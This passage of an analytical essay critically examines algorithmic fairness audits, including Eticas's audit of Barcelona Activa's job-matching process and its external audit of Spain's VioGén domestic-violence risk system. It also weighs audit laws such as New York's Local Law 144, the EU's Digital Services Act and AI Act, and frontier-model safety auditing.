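The most recent of the three audits covers Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell published it in August 2026 as part of an EU research project on discrimination in hiring. The data run from September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

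She divides the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, then runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist by hand, and the employer interviews and decides. Neither the agency nor the auditors could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did.

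Overall hiring was balanced. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. But shortlisting rates differed a good deal between types of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
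| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were at a disadvantage for full-time and better-paid jobs, and two of the ratios were below 0.80. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched to men. There was a gap in men's favour within 15 of 20 sectors, so the mix of sectors does not fully explain the gap. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4 percent of women and 13.3 percent of men.

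Comparison with official labour statistics showed that people over 55, who make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force, were missing altogether. Galdón-Clavell lists several possible reasons, including failure to register them, search practices, employers' requirements and a rule that cut them from the dataset. Their complete absence over five years seems more likely to result from an age limit or a data-cleaning rule than from analysts passing over older people one at a time.

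### What the Barcelona data cannot settle

Galdón-Clavell says the audit does not establish cause. The data contain education but not skills or work experience, so she could not compare equally qualified men and women. She argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, decide who is matched to a vacancy. But one of her charts labels the salary bands by the "role applied to". If candidates chose some of the vacancies, their choices could explain part of the gap.

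It is also unclear how much the software and the staff each contributed to women's absence from shortlists. A woman may be missing because TalentClue never returned her profile, because the analyst's keywords excluded her or because the analyst rejected her. The agency did not record the keywords analysts used, the profiles their searches left out or their reasons for rejecting candidates.

The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results because they treat entries as independent, even though one person can appear in many entries and one analyst makes many decisions. If an analyst passes over the same woman for 40 vacancies, the test treats her as 40 different women. This matters less for a large, consistent gap than for a ratio such as 0.786, which is barely under the warning level. It matters most for small groups, such as non-binary candidates, who had only 285 entries,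 perhaps from a handful of people. Analysts shortlisted them at 0.295 times the rate for men, a result that Galdón-Clavell rightly calls indicative.

Some of the published figures also need checking. According to the audit, the agency forwarded 0.077 percent of 242 non-EU candidates to employers, but a single candidate would be 0.4 percent of that group. The headline finding of balanced hiring also has a weakness, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after sending them a shortlist.

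### Would a New York audit have missed all this?

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York City requires would have looked at overall hiring, found no significant gap and passed the system. The city's rules do not quite match that description. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines the selection rate as the share of people who move forward in the hiring process or whom the tool assigns to a category. Its example counts applicants selected for an interview after an employer has used the tool. The closest equivalent in Barcelona is the shortlist, which comes before the employer's final choice.

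In 2017, men's shortlisting rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, and the overall rate was about 18 percent. This implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.70, well below the common warning level. By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points and the overall rate to about 9 percent, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.87. An annual audit based on shortlists would probably have flagged the system in 2017 and might well have passed it in 2022, though the 2017 data start only in September.

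New York's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not require any breakdown by age, salary or contract type, or any comparison with the local population. A New York report did not have to include any of the five disparities that Galdón-Clavell says a narrower audit would miss, such as the absence of people over 55.

TalentClue might also have fallen outside the law, because Barcelona's analysts reviewed profiles by hand. The rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. Testing only the platform's own selections would also have required a record of the profiles it left out, which nobody kept. Her broader criticism is therefore better supported than the specific comparison with final hires.

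### The case for continuous evaluation

The fall in the gender gap from 6.5 to 1.3 points is Galdón-Clavell's main evidence for checking systems continuously. She found no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately intervening. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. Lower rates alone would shrink a gap measured in percentage points, but they don't fully explain the change, because the ratio between men's and women's rates also improved, from about 0.70 to 0.87. An audit in 2017 would have been a poor guide to 2022, whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs changed.

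In continuous evaluation, as Galdon-Clavell describes it, the organisation using a system tracks chosen fairness measures while the system runs. A disparity above a set threshold triggers a review, and outside evaluators can help with the analysis. Independent audits continue alongside this monitoring and can use its records.

Her own study shows that one audit can reconstruct a trend if the organisation has kept dated records. But a single audit cannot warn anyone in time. The Barcelona data end in September 2022, and the results came out almost four years later. By then, many of the people affected had presumably found work elsewhere or given up.

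Monitoring with a fixed threshold would produce false alarms, because rates for small groups fluctuate from month to month. Splitting the data by age, sex, salary and sector at once would produce more. Monitoring would also be of limited use without better records, so Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies log search terms and analysts' interventions and make access to vendors' evaluation results a condition of purchase. The EU's AI Act already requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but she points out that the organisations using the systems hold much of the relevant hiring data. She does not report whether Barcelona Activa has adopted any of her recommendations.

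## Who should audit, with what access and under what obligation

Laura's developer and Barcelona Activa gave the auditors their records, but many system owners refuse to. An Eticas spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to 'adversarial' algorithmic auditing* that most companies it contacts before an outside audit never reply, and that none has offered access in response to a published audit.

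### Working from outside

An auditor without access has to rely on what a system reveals to its users. In scraping, the auditor sends a website many queries, varying conditions such as the country they come from, and records the results. With test accounts, the auditor invents users who differ in one respect and compares what the site shows them. Crowdsourcing uses real people's data, which they either download and donate or share through a browser extension. Interviews can cover things no website displays, such as how an official filled in a form.

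Eticas Foundation lists the weaknesses of each method. A platform's terms may forbid automated queries, and the platform may detect them and return results that no real user would see. Test accounts lack the cookies that real users accumulate. Donated data reflects real use, but volunteers rarely represent all users, and the data cannot show what caused a difference. Interviews can uncover harm but may not show whether a system is biased.

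Eticas has used these methods to study YouTube's portrayal of migrants, the ride-hailing apps Uber, Bolt and Cabify in Spain, and TikTok. For TikTok, it trained nine accounts to reflect different attitudes to migration and collected 1,620 recommended videos around the 2022 US midterm elections. TikTok showed every account almost no political content about migration. Earlier press investigations had found that TikTok picked up users' political interests within two hours, so Eticas suggested that the company had changed its algorithm. That is possible, but the accounts were bots using the browser version, and TikTok may have treated them differently from people on phones.

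### The VioGén audit

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for assessing whether a woman who has reported a violent partner is likely to suffer further violence. A police officer questions her and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines the police protection she receives.

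Eticas asked the ministry about VioGén in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. Eticas offered a free, confidential audit, but the ministry never took up the offer. In 2021 Eticas began an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of survivors. Eticas Foundation published it in 2022 as *The External Audit of the VioGén System*.

The auditors started with a public record of women whose partners or former partners had killed them. Between 2009 and 2019, in the regions that use VioGén, 347 of these women had never reported their partner to the police and 126 had. Of the 126, only 55 had a protection order. The auditors counted the other 71 as cases in which VioGén had underestimated the risk, and compared groups:

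| Women who had reported their partner | Had a protection order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With children | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Without children | 6 of 21 | 29% |
| With underage children | 30 of 68 | 44% |
| Without underage children | 24 of 53 | 45% |
| Spanish | 34 of 80 | 43% |
| Foreign | 21 of 46 | 46% |

The auditors concluded from this that women without children were "systematically assigned lower risk scores". The data do not support that. The auditors never saw a risk score, and judges, not VioGén, issue protection orders, as the auditors acknowledge elsewhere. The finding also rests on 21 women. If three more of them had received orders, the gap would have been only five percentage points. There is also no gap between women with and without underage children, although one would expect officials to pay most attention to motherhood when the children are underage.

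The dataset is also biased because it includes only women who died. If protection orders save lives, it leaves out the women they saved, which makes the system look worse than it was.

Other findings are more solid. Nearly three quarters of the women who died had never gone to the police, so no improvement to the scoring could have helped them. The auditors also found in the developers' published work that the resources available for protection were one criterion for setting the cut-offs between risk levels. A woman's official risk level therefore depends partly on how much protection the police can provide. Eticas went further and said that funding cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection, but it had no evidence that anyone moves the cut-offs when budgets change.

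The auditors said VioGén was in practice an automated system, because officers left its score unchanged in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2014 source. Officers also enter the answers that produce the score, so they may have less reason to change it.

The most useful evidence came from interviews with 31 women who had been through the process. More than 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 percent never learned their risk score. Many had answered the questions straight after an assault. One had an anxiety attack during the interview and went to hospital, and another thought the score set the distance for a restraining order. The women came from Ana Bella's network and don't represent all users, but their accounts still show that a form completed in shock may contain bad data, which an auditor looking only at the code would have missed.

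Eticas recommended that officers justify every score in writing, including those they accept. In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, Galdon-Clavell explained that an overworked officer will otherwise tend to approve whatever the system suggests.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk seven weeks before her husband killed her, though it also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. The government announced an overhaul of the system in January 2025. According to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), the new version no longer classes anyone as "no risk" and asks police for more detail. Both changes match complaints in the 2022 audit, but they came nearly three years later, after a good deal of press criticism, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

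### Is the black box a myth?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the AI "black box" is, in their experience, "largely a myth". They mean that auditors mostly need to know what happened to people, not the numerical weights inside a model. The VioGén case partly supports them, because its developers had published the statistical model and the ministry withheld the data. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires worked from the published method of a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy and found that its training data were contaminated.

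But owners usually control the data on outcomes too, and poor data can mislead an auditor. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and one predicting healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had a simple job, to estimate differences between groups, and worked with one of three kinds of access:

- Summary statistics only.
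- Records on individuals, including the model's outputs.
- Records on individuals without the model's outputs.

They found that common privacy protections, such as sharing less data or anonymising it, can sharply increase errors in estimates made from individual records.

Auditors need enough data to measure disparities precisely. Suppose a system selects 40 percent of men and 36 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.90. An auditor with records on only 50 women would typically measure a selection rate for women between 23 and 49 percent. Even with an exact figure for men, the measured ratio could fall anywhere from 0.57 to 1.23. With records on 5,000 women, the range would be about 0.87 to 0.93. Some privacy techniques remove unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities, and a larger sample may not correct for that.

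Privacy and accuracy don't always conflict. Zaccour and colleagues note that adding random noise to totals, such as counts of correct and incorrect predictions, reduces their accuracy only slightly because one person barely changes a total. Good summary tables may therefore be more useful than heavily altered individual records, provided the auditor can trust whoever compiled them.

The two positions are compatible if "black box" refers only to model weights. But barriers to access in general are not a myth, as two cases in Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own paper show. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of Samagra Vedika, a record-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana, because the authorities denied it access. In Buenos Aires, it took a court order to establish that officials had run face recognition searches for over 15,000 people who were not listed as fugitives,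 although the law allowed searches only for fugitives.

### Who pays and who publishes

Galdon-Clavell's firm, Eticas, sells audits, and its nonprofit arm, the Eticas Foundation, publishes methods and argues for more auditing. She is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. She and Magaard disclose these roles. A rule requiring independent audits would bring her firm business, though that doesn't make her arguments wrong.

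Whoever pays for an individual audit can also shape it. Galdón-Clavell reports that the funding conditions for the Barcelona Activa audit restricted it to bias. She had identified privacy and governance as possible risks but did not assess them.

Outside audits can also have backers with a stake in the result. Eticas audited the ride-hailing apps with two organisations that advocate for taxi workers, whose industry competes with those apps. It reported that the apps' prices appeared to move together on some important routes, which it said suggested indirect price-fixing. Cabify denied this and said it sets its prices independently. Companies facing the same demand can also set similar prices without colluding.

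Critics call it "audit-washing" when an audit makes a system look accountable without examining it properly. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an owner could hand over poor data, take credit for cooperating and keep the disparities hidden. An Eticas researcher, making the reasonable case that journalists and affected communities can audit too, told Computer Weekly that an auditor's method matters more than the auditor's identity. But Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum argue in *Community-led AI Audits* that independence matters because developers have the wrong incentives when they report on themselves. A paying client may also determine which methods the auditor can use.

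Galdon-Clavell's main safeguard is to write publication into the contract before anyone knows the findings. Her evidence comes largely from Eticas's own record. Of its three audits for owners or funders in Latin America, only the audit of Robot Laura is public. The commissioning institutions never released the child-welfare report, and the audit of a national job-matching system with more than 25,000 registered job seekers is also unpublished. Galdon-Clavell and Magaard conclude that without regulation, accountability depends on whether the audit is published.

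Publication helped with Laura, because outsiders can check the auditors' figures as well as the company's system, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also point to medicine, where the share of large, publicly funded US cardiovascular trials reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent before researchers had to register trials in advance to 8 percent afterwards. Other changes in research practice may explain part of that fall, but it is still a good reason to set an audit's terms before the results are known.

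She also wants funders to pay for evaluation out of the system's own budget, and to continue the evaluation after launch. Eticas recommends repeating internal audits at least once a year. None of these proposals settles who chooses the auditor. If the system's owner does, an auditor hoping for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and annual audits could make this worse. A funder or regulator could choose the auditor instead.

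### What audit laws have achieved

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use covered hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18, or about 5 percent, had posted an audit, and nearly all the posted impact ratios were above 0.80.

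Galdón-Clavell cites this as 5 percent of "covered employers", but Wright and colleagues could not tell which employers the law covered. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tool, so a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, judged itself exempt or used no such tool. The high pass rate is also hard to interpret, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law never applied, and its ratio is then never published. The numbers are therefore better evidence that the audit requirement is badly designed than that hiring tools are fair.

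The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about auditors. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, although they can remove confidential material. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters during the previous year. This second rule would exclude a firm that had recently helped design the fixes it was checking.

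The EU's AI Act requires much less outside scrutiny than Galdon-Clavell wants. Lawmakers postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, until December 2, 2027. Most suppliers of these systems can assess their own compliance, and the Act involves an outside body mainly for some biometric systems. A hiring platform could therefore comply without the kind of independent audit she proposes.

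### The Global South and its funders

In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They put the number of audits by the strictest definition at roughly ten to fifteen. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

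The count is imprecise. The paper individually describes eight completed audits, including the two that Eticas's clients never released and three of commercial face or speech recognition services in India. It also mentions more than a dozen Chilean assessments and thirteen of Eticas's own, which would take the total well above twenty if each one counted separately. The count may also omit reports in local languages. Even a total several times higher, though, would be small compared with the number of systems.

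Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of paid demand, not a lack of skill, and appeal to development banks and foundations. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to require it in proportion to a system's power over people, focus it on effects and include it in their existing project checks. They also want funders to guarantee publication and invest in tools that do not depend on one vendor, and they want evaluators to come from the regions where the systems operate.

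The appeal has a practical advantage because a funder can change its grant conditions without waiting for a law. Eticas's work with the German development agency GIZ suggests that evaluation is also feasible. Development teams shared code, data and documents for the thirteen assessments, although these were lighter than full audits. But the teams got no certificate, contract or extra funding for acting on the recommendations, so a one-off assessment may achieve little.

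The proposal's weakness is that funders want their projects to look successful. A funder prompted the child-welfare audit, but the public never saw the report. The publication clause therefore matters most, because without it a funder can require an audit, learn that the system has serious defects and withhold the report.

### Frontier models and systems in use

Galdon-Clavell's last complaint is that the AI safety institutes set up by several governments since 2023 have the wrong focus. They mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. She and Magaard say the institutes have no mandate to monitor systems in use or measure the effects on the people those systems score.

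This seems broadly right about welfare scores and hiring tools, but too sweeping about effects on people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes a survey of about 2,000 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. The survey studied AI in use, though not systems that make decisions about individuals. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) as evidence of the institutes' narrow focus. That report covers only general-purpose AI, but it does discuss bias, privacy and jobs.

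There is also a strong case for testing frontier models. An audit of effects can't begin until the effects have occurred. That works for a hiring tool, where harm builds up over thousands of decisions and an auditor can still help later applicants, but it would be a terrible way to find out whether a model can carry out a major cyberattack. A model can also be dangerous inside the company that built it before release, and a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it.

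Tests like these would not have helped the children in the Latin American system. Its model was dangerous because officials used it to predict the wrong thing and applied it to teenagers who were not represented in its training data. Galdon-Clavell's comparison with drug testing supports doing both.

The White House said in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

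These would be second-party audits, in which the companies hire their own auditors. The announced terms don't specify what the auditors can see or whether they will publish their findings, the two conditions that mattered most in Eticas's own audits. The audits would cover the companies' models and controls, so an employer or welfare agency that uses one of those models to rank people would still need a separate audit.
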